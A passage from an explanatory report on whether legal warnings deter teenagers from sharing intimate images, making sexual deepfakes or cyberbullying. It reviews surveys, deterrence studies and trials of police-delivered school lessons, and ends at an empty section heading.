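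The question assumed, though, that somebody had already reported the offence. A student who thinks that one case in ten gets reported, and that 36 per cent of those lead to trouble, puts the overall chance at 3.6 per cent. Students who agree on the 36 per cent may still disagree about whether their friends would ever report them. Students with more faith in the university's own offices for dealing with such cases were somewhat less likely to have shared an image, which is the one hint of deterrence. There was no such link with faith in the police. Students who trust their university may also differ from the others in many other ways.

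All these surveys concern real images. A similar survey on sexual deepfakes would include few teenagers who had made one. If 2 per cent of teenagers have made a deepfake of someone else, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. If 78 per cent of teenagers know or guess that doing so is illegal, and this makes no difference to what they do, only four or five of those 20 would be unaware of the law, which is too few for a useful comparison.

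### How a survey can hide deterrence

Some people learn the law because they broke it, which is a case of reverse causation. For example, a boy shows a classmate's nude to his friends, a teacher finds out, and the head teacher tells him and his parents that he has committed a crime. When a researcher questions him the following year, he truthfully says that he knows the law and has shared a nude. He now counts as someone the law failed to deter, although he knew nothing about it when he shared the image.

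Even a few sharers who learn the law only after being caught can hide a large deterrent effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, half know the law from the start. Of those who know it, 12 per cent later share someone's nude, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't, so knowing the law reduces sharing by two-fifths. Adults then catch some of the sharers who hadn't known the law and explain it to them.

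| When the researcher asks | Know the law and have shared | Don't know the law and have shared |
|---|---|---|
| Before adults catch anyone | 60 of 500 (12%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| After 24 sharers learn the law by getting caught | 84 of 524 (16%) | 76 of 476 (16%) |
| After 50 sharers learn it that way | 110 of 550 (20%) | 50 of 450 (11%) |

Although the deterrent effect is the same in all three rows, the survey shows no difference between the groups if 24 of the 100 learned the law this way. If 50 did, knowing the law appears to nearly double the rate of sharing.

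Ordinary lessons also distort the comparison, but less severely. If a school assembly later reaches 24 per cent of everyone who didn't know the law, whether or not they have shared anything, the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 6.5. Lucky guesses also shrink the gap. If half of those who don't know the law guess correctly that sharing is illegal, they appear in the survey as aware, and the original 8-point gap falls to about 5.

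There is some evidence that adults respond to incidents in this way. In the MediaSmarts survey, young people whose parents had discussed whether sharing sexts was right or wrong were somewhat more likely to have done two of the nine kinds of sharing. Those who had school lessons about sexting were slightly more likely to have sent sexts of themselves. Johnson and colleagues suspected that parents and teachers raise the subject after a problem arises. That seems a better explanation than that the discussions and lessons prompted young people to sext, although the data fit both.

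Very few offenders probably learn the law from the police. Of the 131 students in Said and McNealey's sample who had shared an image, only one said anyone had reported them to the police for it. If reverse causation, in which offending leads young people to learn the law, is hiding a large deterrent effect, nearly all of that learning must come from parents, schools and friends.

Another problem is confounding, where a third factor influences both what people know and what they do. In Said and McNealey's study, for example, students whom the police had stopped for something other than a traffic offence had 71 per cent higher odds of having shared an intimate image. This is probably because some students take more risks of every kind and also meet more police officers, not because being stopped leads students to share images.

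The same may be true at school. In *Social-Ecological Examination of Non-Consensual Sexting Perpetration among U.S. Adolescents*, Valido, Espelage and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,501 pupils at three high schools in the American Midwest, with an average age of nearly 16. They measured sexual harassment by message, such as sending unwanted sexual pictures, but not the forwarding of nudes. Pupils who did this were also more likely to bully others and commit other delinquent acts. Valido and colleagues didn't ask what pupils knew about the law. But pupils who are often in trouble have probably heard more warnings than others, which could make warnings seem ineffective even if they work.

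Age can distort the results in either direction. In the MediaSmarts survey, about a quarter of 16- and 17-year-olds had sent a sext, compared with about half of 20-year-olds. The share who had passed on other people's pictures six or more times rose from 4 per cent at 16 and 17 to 15 per cent at 20. Older people have also had longer to learn the law. Unless researchers compare people of the same age, those who know the law will tend to be older and to have sent and shared more pictures, which hides any deterrent effect.

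Expectations of trouble, by contrast, fall with age, and so does willingness to involve adults. According to The Journalist's Resource, 49 per cent of the youngest children in the US telephone survey described earlier said they would report sexting pictures to the police, compared with 17 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. A study that pools all ages will therefore find that young people who expect trouble sext less, even if expecting trouble doesn't deter them.

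These problems help to explain why Strohmaier's result differs from the Canadian ones, as does the fact that the studies measured different acts. Teenagers who send pictures of themselves put themselves at risk, and may decide against it if they learn of another risk. Showing around a picture of someone else puts most of the risk on that person. Strohmaier also asked what students had known at the time, which in principle avoids reverse causation but depends on memory. The Canadian researchers asked what people knew when surveyed, which avoids the memory problem but allows for reverse causation.

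Even so, the results on non-consensual sharing are most simply explained if knowing about the law, by itself, changes behaviour little. If it had a large deterrent effect, reverse causation or confounding would have to roughly cancel that effect in two separate Canadian samples, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence. Surveys of this size would often miss a small effect even without such cancellation.

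A better study would ask several thousand pupils who have never shared a nude what they think the law is, then ask the same pupils a year later whether they have shared one. This would show whether knowing the law came before the offending, but cautious pupils might still both know more and offend less. Only a trial that teaches the law to some pupils, chosen at random, would also rule out that explanation.

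### "It would have deterred me"

Researchers have also asked people whether knowing the law would have stopped them. In Strohmaier's survey, 59 per cent said that knowing the legal consequences "would have" or "probably would have" deterred them from sexting as minors. This is weaker evidence than a correlation, though policymakers may find it more persuasive because it seems to come straight from the people concerned.

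The students' own behaviour suggests they overestimated how much the law would have influenced them. Overall, 39 per cent had known the law and 54 per cent had sexted. If knowing the law had stopped 59 per cent of those who would otherwise have sexted, the sexting rate would have been about 70 per cent among students who hadn't known it and 29 per cent among those who had. That 41-point gap would be very large, but the researchers called the effect modest.

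The students had good reasons to say "I would have stopped". The answer is easy to give, makes them look responsible and suggests that whoever failed to tell them about the penalties was at fault. The question also reminds them of the penalty but not of, say, a boyfriend waiting for a reply. Seventy-one per cent of the students said they knew other teenagers for whom sexting had turned out badly. Some may have heard these stories only later, but those who knew them at the time already had some warning.

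Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017), in *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*, put a similar question to people who had shared someone else's image. They recruited 3,044 American adults through Facebook advertisements between November 2016 and March 2017. The average age was 40, but the rate of sharing was highest among those aged 18 to 25. Of the full sample, 159 people (5.2 per cent) had knowingly shared a sexually explicit image of someone without consent. Eaton and colleagues asked them what might have stopped them and allowed multiple answers. Most chose about five.

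| What might have stopped them | Number out of 159 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing they had to register as a sex offender | 96 | 60% |
| Knowing they could go to prison | 88 | 55% |
| Knowing it was a felony in their state | 81 | 51% |
| Knowing the person could sue them | 74 | 47% |
| Knowing they could be fined | 72 | 45% |
| Knowing it was a minor offence in their state | 71 | 45% |
| Taking more time to think | 66 | 42% |
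| Knowing how much it would hurt the person | 64 | 40% |
| Having to reveal their full name | 50 | 31% |
| Nothing | 20 | 13% |

The researchers offered 13 answers, eight of which were legal penalties, so people who ticked about five were likely to choose several penalties. The list left out "if I had thought I would be caught" and "if my friends had disapproved", although 79 per cent said they had just been sharing the image with friends and meant no harm. The law might have looked much less important with a different list.

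The wording of the top answer also assumes that punishment is certain. Someone who knows that they "had to" register would put perceived certainty in the decision rule at 100 per cent. Real offenders have only a small chance of facing that penalty, which is the main obstacle to deterrence. Even with punishment assumed to be certain, four in ten of Eaton's sharers didn't choose the register.

Some of the 159 may have shared an image when their state had no criminal law against it. Said and McNealey note that 36 states passed laws against this kind of sharing between 2013 and 2017, and Eaton and colleagues asked about sharing at any point in people's lives. For anyone who shared an image in 2010, "if I knew it was a felony in my state" may refer to a law that their state had not yet passed.

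The answers are more useful for comparing penalties, because the same people judged all of them under the same artificial conditions. Seventy-one people said that knowing the act was a minor offence might have stopped them. Making it a felony added only ten people, and sex offender registration, which can last for decades, added 25. Even with the punishment treated as certain, most of the deterrence these people imagined came from the act being an offence at all.

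## Why might a known penalty fail to change a teenager's decision?

A teenager can know that forwarding a nude is a crime and still expect, usually correctly, that it will never reach court. This low risk is the simplest explanation for why a warning fails. Many teenagers also worry more about their parents than about the police, and they weigh a penalty that is months away against an immediate reward.

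### Few offenders get caught

Said and McNealey's 2021 survey of American students, who were about 20 on average, gives a rough idea of the risk of punishment. The police heard of one in 131 sharers in that sample, and the students guessed that 36 per cent of such cases lead to trouble. If both figures hold more widely, the authorities punish about one sharer in 360. Because the sample was small, the true proportion reported could be nearly 5 per cent. Most of these students had shown the image to somebody in person, which leaves less of a trail than forwarding it.

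The evidence on sexual deepfakes is thinner. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, by Flynn, Powell and colleagues, draws on interviews in Australia with ten people who had made such images and 15 victims. Medianet (2025), an Australian news-release service, reports that none of the ten had faced legal consequences and that victims had little or no recourse even when the police knew. The sample is so small that the true rate of legal consequences could be as high as one in four, and someone awaiting trial is unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

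The risk of being caught is low partly because targets and witnesses often stay silent. Anonymity has little to do with it, at least for cyberbullying. In a 2016 lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, Justin Patchin said that 85 per cent of the time the person responsible belongs to the victim's social circle, and that the messages are always evidence. Yet 70 per cent or more of the targets of bullying or cyberbullying tell no adult, according to WisContext's summary of the lecture, *Social Connections Can Intensify And Alleviate Cyberbullying* (2017). Parents rarely see fake nudes, and students may not report them either. A Wall Street Journal article, written in the months after the Westfield case and republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, described a survey in which students said they wouldn't tell their school about such images in a group chat because they feared getting into trouble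 themselves.

When an adult does find out, several people can still keep the case out of court. A head teacher may treat it as a school matter. The police may give a warning or take no formal action, as they often do with teenage sexting in England and Wales. Prosecutors in many places can offer diversion, where the young person might, for example, attend a course or make amends to the victim instead of facing trial. Similar acts can therefore have very different outcomes. To Vima's article mentions a middle school in Beverly Hills, California, that expelled five pupils over AI-generated nudes of classmates, and two boys at a Miami middle school who were arrested and charged.

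An official charging rate can greatly overstate a teenage offender's risk of being charged, because it covers only the offences that police record. If police record one case in 100 and charge a fifth of those, the official rate will be 20 per cent, but an offender's real chance of being charged will be 0.2 per cent.

A lenient penalty may deter the same person from offending again almost as well as a harsh one. The best evidence comes from a study that followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after courts found them guilty of serious offences, mostly felonies. They were 16 on average when they joined, between 2000 and 2003. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports that those sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation. But courts send the riskiest offenders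 to institutions, and once the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds, the difference essentially disappeared. Longer stays didn't reduce reoffending either. However, classmates who hear that someone got only a quiet warning may conclude that nothing much happens to offenders.

### Parents and teachers count for more than police

Patchin and Hinduja (2018), in *Deterring Teen Bullying*, tested whether it matters who does the punishing. They asked about 1,000 pupils at two American middle schools (usually ages 11 to 14) how likely their parents, the school or the police were to punish them for bullying or cyberbullying, and compared the answers with what the pupils admitted doing. In a lecture given before the paper was published, Patchin reported that 77 per cent expected the school to punish bullying but only about 30 per cent expected the police to, with very similar figures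 for cyberbullying.

Pupils who thought their school or parents would punish them were significantly less likely to bully or cyberbully. Those who expected the police to punish them also did it less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Patchin told the audience that it "might as well have been zero", which goes too far because an effect can be real without being statistically significant. Fear of the police and fear of a head teacher may differ less in their effects than the significance tests suggest.

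Experience could also produce this pattern, even if nobody is deterred. A pupil who has insulted a classmate online for months, unnoticed, has learned that his school and parents probably won't punish him, but almost nothing about the police, who seldom deal with well-behaved pupils or ordinary bullies. In a one-off survey, bullies would therefore expect less punishment from school and parents than other pupils do, while both groups would hold similar views about the police.

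An earlier and larger survey supports the result for parents and schools but can't settle the comparison. *Social Influences on Cyberbullying Behaviors Among Middle and High School Students* (Hinduja and Patchin, 2013) reports a survey of about 4,400 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 18, in one large school district in the southern United States. (The paper dates the survey to spring 2010, but a later summary dates it to 2012.) Five questions asked pupils how likely a cyberbully was to be caught, to be punished by the school and to be punished by parents, and how seriously teachers took bullying and cyberbullying. Pupils with higher combined scores on these questions were less likely to have cyberbullied anyone in the previous 30 days. None of the five questions mentioned the police.

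Informal sanctions probably deter more than legal penalties. As the decision rule implies, a small punishment that is likely and quick can outweigh a court's, and parents can take away a phone without proving anything. Patchin also describes what criminologists call "virtual supervision", in which a teenager who is close to a parent, coach or teacher behaves as if that person were in the room, even when there is no chance of being found out. A law cannot create this effect, which is closer to conscience than to deterrence.

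Fear of parents also won't deter a teenager who doesn't expect them to find out. 404 Media reported on a 2026 case at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, where a boy allegedly used an app to put five classmates' faces onto nude bodies. When a friend messaged him that he would "literally be dead" if his parents knew, the boy replied that the $250 he had spent was worth every penny.

Pupils may not notice when a school punishes more often. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms of decision-making* cites two studies of American schools in which the actual risk of punishment was only weakly associated with the risk that children perceived. A school has an advantage over a court because pupils know the people involved, but a policy in its handbook may still change very little.

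### Good reasoning, poor timing

By about 15, teenagers can reason about risk as well as adults, according to the psychological research that Loughran and colleagues summarise. But their impulse control, ability to think ahead and resistance to friends' influence keep developing into early adulthood. A 15-year-old may therefore answer every question about the law correctly in class and still forward a picture that night, when he is excited and his friends are waiting for it. Explaining the penalty more clearly would mostly improve his reasoning about risk, which is already well developed.

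Friends also affect the decision, because they can reward cyberbullying with laughter or attention and their own behaviour is evidence of how risky it is. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 62 per cent of pupils who said most or all of their friends had cyberbullied someone in the previous six months had done so themselves in the last 30 days, compared with 4 per cent of those who said none of their friends had. The gap is large, but it overstates the influence of friends, since young people choose friends who resemble them and pupils who bully may assume that everyone else does. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Social Influences on Cyberbullying* adds that the expected reaction of adults made less difference among pupils whose friends bullied others. If so, fear of how adults will react has the least effect in the groups where cyberbullying is most common.

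Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that nearly one in five American teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey had made AI sexual imagery or knew someone who had. Teenagers who know someone who made it usually also know whether that person faced any consequences.

### Young offenders do respond to risk

Deterrence can work on teenagers, even if they are impulsive. In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) used the interviews from Philadelphia and Phoenix to see how experience changes young people's estimates of the chance of getting caught. Those who committed one crime and were arrested for it raised their estimate by 6.3 per cent, compared with what it would have been without the arrest. Getting away with a crime lowered the estimate. Matsueda, Kreager and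 Huizinga found similar learning among high-risk young people in Denver, whose thefts and violence also fitted a model in which people weigh risks against rewards.

"Bayesian" here means that people combine what they already believed with what they have just seen, and that the more they have seen, the less any new case moves them. A simple version treats a belief as a tally of *n* past cases, of which *k* ended in punishment:

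$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{k + \text{new punishments}}{n + \text{new cases}}$$

Suppose two pupils both estimate the risk of punishment at 30 per cent, one from 10 cases and the other from 100. If the school punishes somebody in the next case, the first pupil's estimate rises to 36 per cent (4 in 11), but the second's rises only to about 31 per cent (31 in 101). If pupils instead share five nudes without consequences, the first pupil's estimate falls to 20 per cent and the second's to just under 29. Anwar and Loughran likewise found that an arrest had less effect on experienced offenders.

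A higher estimate of the risk may not change what people do. Loughran and colleagues report that, in the same group of offenders, differences in perceived risk had no detectable effect on offending below about 30 per cent. Between 30 and 90 per cent, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it fell faster still. The researchers think offenders ignore small threats because they don't find them credible.

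If teenagers who share images behave the same way, penalty messages are much less likely to deter them than the decision rule implies. In the worked example, raising the perceived chance from 1 to 10 per cent was enough to stop the boy. With a threshold at 30 per cent, that increase would have no effect. But the threshold comes from young people who had committed serious offences and were describing crimes such as theft and assault. A much smaller risk might deter a pupil with no record, a university place to lose and only a mild wish to join in.

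These studies show that young people can be deterred and that they learn about risk mainly from what happens to them and the people they know, but not that a talk can replace that experience.

### Turning 18

The age-of-majority studies mentioned earlier are useful because punishment gets harsher overnight, while friends, impulses and police stay much the same. In one of them, *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) obtained the exact dates of birth and offence for every felony arrest in Florida between 1995 and 2002. They then followed people who had been arrested before age 17.

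Exact dates mattered because annual figures mix two effects. If 18-year-olds commit fewer crimes than 17-year-olds, they may fear prison, or more of them may already be in prison and unable to offend. Lee and McCrary found that the second effect appears within 30 days of an arrest. Around the 18th birthday, the odds of offending fell by about 2 per cent, and the data ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. The published version, *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), has the same figures.

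Perhaps these young people didn't know how much the punishment had changed. *Crime and Expected Punishment* (Hjalmarsson, 2008) offers some support for this. It found that the perceived chance of jail rose by about five points, which appears to be substantially less than the real increase. If ignorance is the explanation, better information should help.

Lee and McCrary prefer another explanation, that young offenders think only a short way ahead. The later years of a long sentence make it more frightening only if the person cares about those years now. The table shows how much worse a longer sentence seems to people who give each year 95, 50 or 20 per cent of the weight of the year before. These percentages are invented, and the first year has a weight of 1.

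| Weight on each further year | One-year sentence | Two-year sentence | Ten-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.95 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

For the person in the bottom row, ten years in prison is only a quarter worse than one year, so a teacher could quote the correct maximum sentence and add almost nothing to his fear. Delay also weakens the threat. A penalty eight months away would keep 97, 63 and 34 per cent of its force for the three people, from most to least patient, if they believed it was coming. For a sharer whose true risk of punishment is one in several hundred, the low odds weaken the threat far more than the delay does.

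Estimates of how much longer sentences deter crime vary widely. Economists express them as an elasticity, the percentage by which crime falls for each 1 per cent increase in punishment. The largest reduction consistent with Lee and McCrary's model and data is 0.13 per cent for young offenders. They calculate that California's three-strikes law, which cut crime by about a fifth but at least quadrupled the expected sentence, implies a reduction of only about 0.07 per cent. In a 1998 study, the economist Steven Levitt estimated 0.40 per cent for violent crime by juveniles, but he used annual data, so some of the fall in crime may have come from young people being locked up rather than deterred. His data also included first-time and occasional offenders, who may be easier to deter than the people in Lee and McCrary's Florida data and are more like the average pupil in a lesson.

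Two other studies suggest that comparing offending just before and after the birthday when adult penalties begin may miss some deterrence. Arora argues in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment* that people who look ahead change their behaviour years before that birthday, because a criminal career is less worth building if adult courts will soon punish it. In American data, arrests of 13-to-16-year-olds for gang-related offences rose after policy changes that delayed adult punishment. This is a serious objection for gang crime, where experience is useful later, but it is hard to see how it applies to a boy forwarding a nude, who isn't building a criminal career.

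In Sweden, where courts give shorter prison sentences for crimes committed before the age of 21, Tyrefors Hinnerich, Palme and Priks found that offending rose in the week before the 21st birthday and fell in the week after. Some young adults evidently knew the rule and could plan around it. But harsher punishment did not permanently reduce their crime, so they seem to have committed some offences earlier and then continued offending.

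These studies are evidence about how young people respond to heavier punishment in general, and the typical response is small. None of them measured sexting, non-consensual sharing or cyberbullying.

### What young people get out of it

Some people make fakes for reasons that a penalty hardly affects. Flynn and colleagues identified four motives among their ten interviewees: curiosity, causing harm, approval from friends, and money through sextortion (threatening to release images unless the victim pays). All ten had also shared the images they made, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), Monash University's account of the study. They sent them to victims, put them in WhatsApp groups or AirDropped them, and one printed them on T-shirts. Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, least of all among schoolchildren, but they show that people commit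 the same offence for different reasons.

Friends' approval is probably the reason most relevant to schools. Asher Flynn, who led the research, told Monash Lens that some young men encourage making and sharing such images as a way to bond or gain status. In Tech Policy Press' *Minors are on the frontlines of the sexual deepfake epidemic*, the researcher Gjika makes the same argument about both real and fake images, describing boys who circulate pictures of girls to fit in and to display their heterosexuality to one another. Someone with that motive has to share the image to gain approval, so deleting it before friends see it would mean giving up that approval to avoid the risk.

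Others think of what they did as a joke. Several of Flynn's interviewees said this, and in cases involving male victims, the researchers found humour and humiliation as well as sextortion. The same excuse is common for cyberbullying. In surveys summarised by WisContext, teenagers most often said they bullied because they thought it was funny. Another common reason was that the other person had started it. Most of the adults in Eaton's study who had shared real images gave a similar account.

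These explanations come from people with a reason to look harmless. Someone who wanted to humiliate an ex-girlfriend may well tell an interviewer that it was banter. But excuse-making doesn't quite explain Flynn's finding that many participants understood that deepfake abuse is harmful yet didn't recognise the harm in what they had done themselves. Some blamed the victim, and others blamed AI for making the images so easy to produce. They might fully agree with a poster saying that deepfake abuse is a crime and still not think it applied to them.

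The motive also affects which part of the decision a warning could change. Someone who makes a fake out of curiosity and keeps it to himself is very unlikely to be discovered, but even a slight worry could stop him because he may not want it very much. An extortionist already knows he is committing a crime, so only the chance of getting caught will matter to him. A boy who is furious after a break-up may not be thinking about consequences at all. A boy who wants to impress his friends is most likely to stop if they are no longer impressed.

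### What a better message could change

A message about the law could do most for teenagers who don't realise that it covers their own behaviour. A boy who thinks he is joking may not apply "image-based abuse is illegal" to himself. He would find it harder to dismiss "putting a classmate's face on a naked body is a crime, even for a laugh and even if you only show two friends", wherever that is true. The more specific wording would help only those who sincerely think they are doing nothing wrong.

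Changing which consequence the message describes may also help. Most talks dwell on the maximum sentence, which young people rarely expect to face. A lesson could instead point out that the victim will probably know who did it, that the messages are evidence and that the school will tell their parents. The surveys of cyberbullying suggest that this approach is more promising than threats about police, although none of them tested it on image-based abuse.

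Exaggerating the risk of punishment is unlikely to deter pupils for long. If Loughran's threshold applies, a talk would have to persuade them that the chance of punishment is at least 30 per cent, which is almost certainly false for criminal punishment. Some would believe it at first, but like the pupil in the tally example, they would lower their estimate after seeing a few pictures shared without consequences. They might also trust the next speaker less.

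Leaving the risk of being caught vague may deter teenagers more than giving them a false figure. Loughran and colleagues found that, for crimes such as theft, offenders who were unsure about a low risk of being caught were deterred more than those who felt certain of it. A teacher can truthfully say that nobody in a group chat knows which of the others will show it to an adult, but only if someone occasionally does.

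However it is worded, a penalty message can't make victims willing to come forward, give the police time to investigate or stop a 15-year-old from acting on impulse late at night. It can't make a group of friends disapprove, though a lesson that reaches the whole group might start an argument among them. The most useful part of the message may therefore be whom pupils can go to and what will happen next, because every case they report raises the actual chance of being caught. If the school does nothing about the first few reports, other pupils will learn that reporting doesn't help.

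## Do lessons and campaigns about legal consequences change behaviour?

Police talks and school lessons can teach pupils that an act is illegal. Most trials measured only what pupils knew, felt or expected to do, so it is largely unknown whether the teaching changes their behaviour. Programmes against cyberbullying reduce it modestly, but they combine many elements, and nobody has shown that legal warnings contribute to the reduction.

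### What lessons and campaigns contain

Early campaigns about sexting mostly warned the sender. Döring (2014), in *Consensual sexting among adolescents*, examined ten English-language campaigns from the United States, Australia and Europe. All ten urged teenagers not to sext, and nine warned of legal consequences, such as prosecution under child pornography laws. Only five addressed people who forward pictures or join in the bullying that follows. Only MTV's campaign advised teenagers who were going to take pictures anyway, telling them to keep the pictures on their own phones and show them in person.

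One of the ten campaigns came from the child-protection arm of Britain's National Crime Agency and included the film *Exposed*. Döring recorded that it mainly presented girls as the ones who sext. It covered every kind of harm on her list: legal trouble, bullying, lost education, lost jobs and sexual abuse by adults. But it had no message against forwarding pictures. A boy in the audience would have heard a lot about what can happen to a girl who trusts her boyfriend, but little about what could happen to him if he forwarded her picture.

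The Australian Federal Police's ThinkUKnow programme addressed the forwarding of sexual pictures. Its website also told teenagers that an employer, a parent or their own future children might see the pictures, and that sending them could be a child pornography offence.

Ten campaigns are a small sample, and the approach has changed since. The National Crime Agency later produced *Send Me a Pic?*, a set of four 45-minute lessons for pupils aged 12 to 14. Teachers show short films of invented text conversations, and the class discusses pressure, consent and what to do when a group is passing round someone's nude. Barton-Crosby, Duysak and colleagues (2023) explain the change in *Send Me a Pic?*, their plan for a trial of the lessons. They cite a report by the PSHE Association, a British body for teachers of personal and social education, which suggested that young people's decisions about sharing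 nudes depend more on their understanding of consent, healthy relationships and peer pressure than on their understanding of the law.

Two recent British campaigns also put less weight on penalties. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a charity that gets child sexual abuse images removed from the internet, ran *Think Before You Share* for six weeks in June and July 2024. It asked teenagers to think before sharing their own images, not to share anyone else's, and to challenge friends who did. The following winter Fearless, the youth service of the charity Crimestoppers, ran a Scottish campaign on sextortion, including blackmail with images that criminals had faked with AI. It told victims not to panic, not to pay and to get help. According to Crimestoppers' *Sextortion Phase 1 & 2 Evaluation*, many of the 52 young people who helped design the campaign had concluded from school lessons that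 victims who went to the police would be charged.

Teenagers tend to doubt that warnings work, though a lesson can be effective even if they dislike it. The Education People's *New Research 'Young People and Sexting — Attitudes and Behaviours' Published* reports that young people in UK discussions generally knew about the law but didn't think it was enough to stop someone sending a nude. Girls who spoke to Internet Matters were mostly negative about messages on the "consequences of sharing", and wanted boys to hear about the harm of demanding pictures.

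When young people advise one another, they use the law differently, to protect the person in the picture. Döring found three main tips in online forums: exchange pictures only with someone you trust who sends them too, leave out your face, and threaten legal action if anyone threatens to spread them. The threat of legal action goes to one identifiable person who is about to commit an offence and has good reason to think he would be caught.

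### The best test of a police talk

The most informative trial tested ThinkUKnow, the Australian programme among Döring's ten. Alderman, Ariel and Harinam (2023), in *Can a police‑delivered intervention improve children’ online safety?*, randomly divided about 100 school classes in the Australian Capital Territory into two groups. Uniformed officers gave every class a talk of 60 to 90 minutes, with case studies, videos and questions. One group answered a survey just before the talk and the other just after, so any difference between the groups should reflect the talk.

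The survey covered 1,954 pupils in school years 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14. Their birth years suggest it took place around 2019. Pupils rated the risk of being caught and punished for 14 activities, which directly measures perceived certainty.

| Average result | Years 5–6, before talk | Years 5–6, after talk | Years 7–8, before talk | Years 7–8, after talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on online safety | 73.4% | 80.3% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
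| Correct answers on cyberbullying | 65.8% | 73.2% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| Correct answers on image-based abuse | Not asked | Not asked | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| Perceived certainty (1 to 4) | 3.05 | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.11 |
| Perceived severity (1 to 6) | 4.66 | 4.67 | 4.54 | 4.59 |
| Likelihood of telling the police (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.89 | 4.05 | 4.46 |

Pupils learned something about online safety from the talk, and the younger ones also learned about cyberbullying. The small gain in knowledge about image-based abuse could be due to chance, as could the changes in how certain and severe pupils thought punishment would be. The talk made no clear difference to how likely pupils said they were to cyberbully someone.

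The talk did increase knowledge that cyberbullying is against the law, by more than 40 per cent among pupils in years 7 and 8. Alderman and colleagues estimate that over 1,300 more pupils would know this if the talk reached everyone in those years at the area's public schools, which implies a rise of about 22 percentage points. But the same pupils' beliefs about getting caught barely changed. In the chain of conditions set out at the start, the talk improved knowledge of the law, but its effect seems to have gone no further.

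The trial was large enough to make this result fairly convincing. Judging by how much the classes varied, the talk is unlikely to have raised perceived certainty by more than about 0.2 points on the four-point scale. However, the lack of change may also be because pupils already rated the risk above 3 out of 4 before they met the officer, which left limited room for an increase. A talk might have more effect on 16-year-olds, who expect less trouble, although they also have more reason to disbelieve it.

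Alderman and colleagues asked pupils about their intentions on the day of the talk, so the trial can't show how pupils behaved later. It also tested the whole talk, and the legal content was only part of that. Pupils may not remember much of the talk either. The researchers cite a 2009 evaluation of the British version in which a high proportion of pupils could not recall having the session at all. They suggest that the police consider whether the parts meant to deter offenders should be "reconsidered and overhauled".

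The clearest change in attitude was that pupils in both age groups became more willing to report abuse to the police, though no more willing to tell other adults. They had just spent an hour or more with a police officer, so some of this effect may have worn off soon afterwards. If it lasts, it could matter more than the legal facts, because more reports mean more offenders caught.

### Other trials

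The other trials of police-taught lessons provide less evidence about deterrence. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of police officers in the classroom supporting the PSHE curriculum* (2025) describes a randomised trial in 39 English secondary schools, with pupils aged 13 to 15. Some pupils had three lessons on sexual consent and the law, one of them taught by a police officer. Others had all three from a teacher, and the rest had their school's usual lessons. Pupils answered questions before the lessons, just afterwards, and six to eight weeks later.

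Pupils were asked about their knowledge, trust in the police and willingness to report, but not about offending. Because one group had its usual lessons, the design could otherwise have shown whether teaching the law reduces offending. Pupils in all three groups learned something about consent. Those taught by an officer were more likely to say they would report an incident, but their apparent gain in trust was not statistically significant. A larger trial, *Police in the classroom*, followed pupils of the same ages in 81 schools across England and Wales, again to see whether contact with officers builds trust.

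Police officers already work in many schools in England and Wales, partly to deter violence (Youth Endowment Fund, 2025). A British randomised trial of police-taught lessons, listed in the ISRCTN registry, aims to measure their effect on pupils' involvement in crime, among other outcomes. The lessons cover personal safety, drugs, violence and knives. Even a clear result would therefore be indirect evidence about whether lessons deter a boy from sharing a classmate's nude, an offence that takes seconds and usually stays within his group of friends.

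The trial of *Send Me a Pic?* is closer in subject. Its designers planned to assign schools at random in the 2023–24 school year, with pupils in years 8 and 9. NatCen, the research institute running the trial, was also recruiting schools in 2024, according to its web page *Evaluation of Send Me a Pic?*. Two web searches found no published results. The trial's main measure is whether pupils know how to respond when someone shares a nude without consent. The researchers also planned to measure pupils' confidence in supporting friends and whether they blame victims. If the lessons work as the researchers intend, behaviour should change one to three years later, after the trial's final measurements.

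Researchers have also tested programmes outside Britain and Australia. Mansor, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Based Digital Animated Video Intervention*, tested an animated video with young adults studying for diplomas in Malaysia and measured their intention and willingness to sext. Touloupis (2024), in *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, asked about non-consensual sexting itself, which is a more relevant measure. Of 280 Greek junior high school pupils, 131 took part in a programme that grew out of a European project on bullying, and 149 did not. Because the first group received the whole programme, comparing the groups can't separate the effect of any legal content from that of the rest.

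None of these trials isolates the effect of the legal warning. A PubMed search and three web searches for trials found no study comparing teenagers who had a lesson with a section on penalties with teenagers who had the same lesson without it, though a more thorough search might find one. Surveys can't isolate the effect either, although the MediaSmarts survey of Canadians aged 16 to 20 found no association between school lessons on sexting and sharing other people's pictures.

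### Courses for teenagers who have been caught

Some courts use lessons as a penalty. Texas law lets judges order teenagers to take a course on the risks of sexting after a sexting offence. The Texas School Safety Center's online course, another of Döring's ten campaigns, is of this kind and has seven modules. Such a course, whether used as diversion or as a penalty, has an advantage over a school assembly because everyone taking it already knows that offenders sometimes get caught.

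A low recorded reoffending rate would be poor evidence that such a course works. Suppose 200 teenagers complete a course and half later share someone else's nude. If the police hear about only one in 131 of these cases, as in Said and McNealey's sample, the official records will probably show one reoffender or none, and the course will seem almost perfectly successful. Researchers would need to ask the teenagers in confidence what they had done, and compare them with similar teenagers the court had not sent on the course.

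### Evaluations without a comparison group

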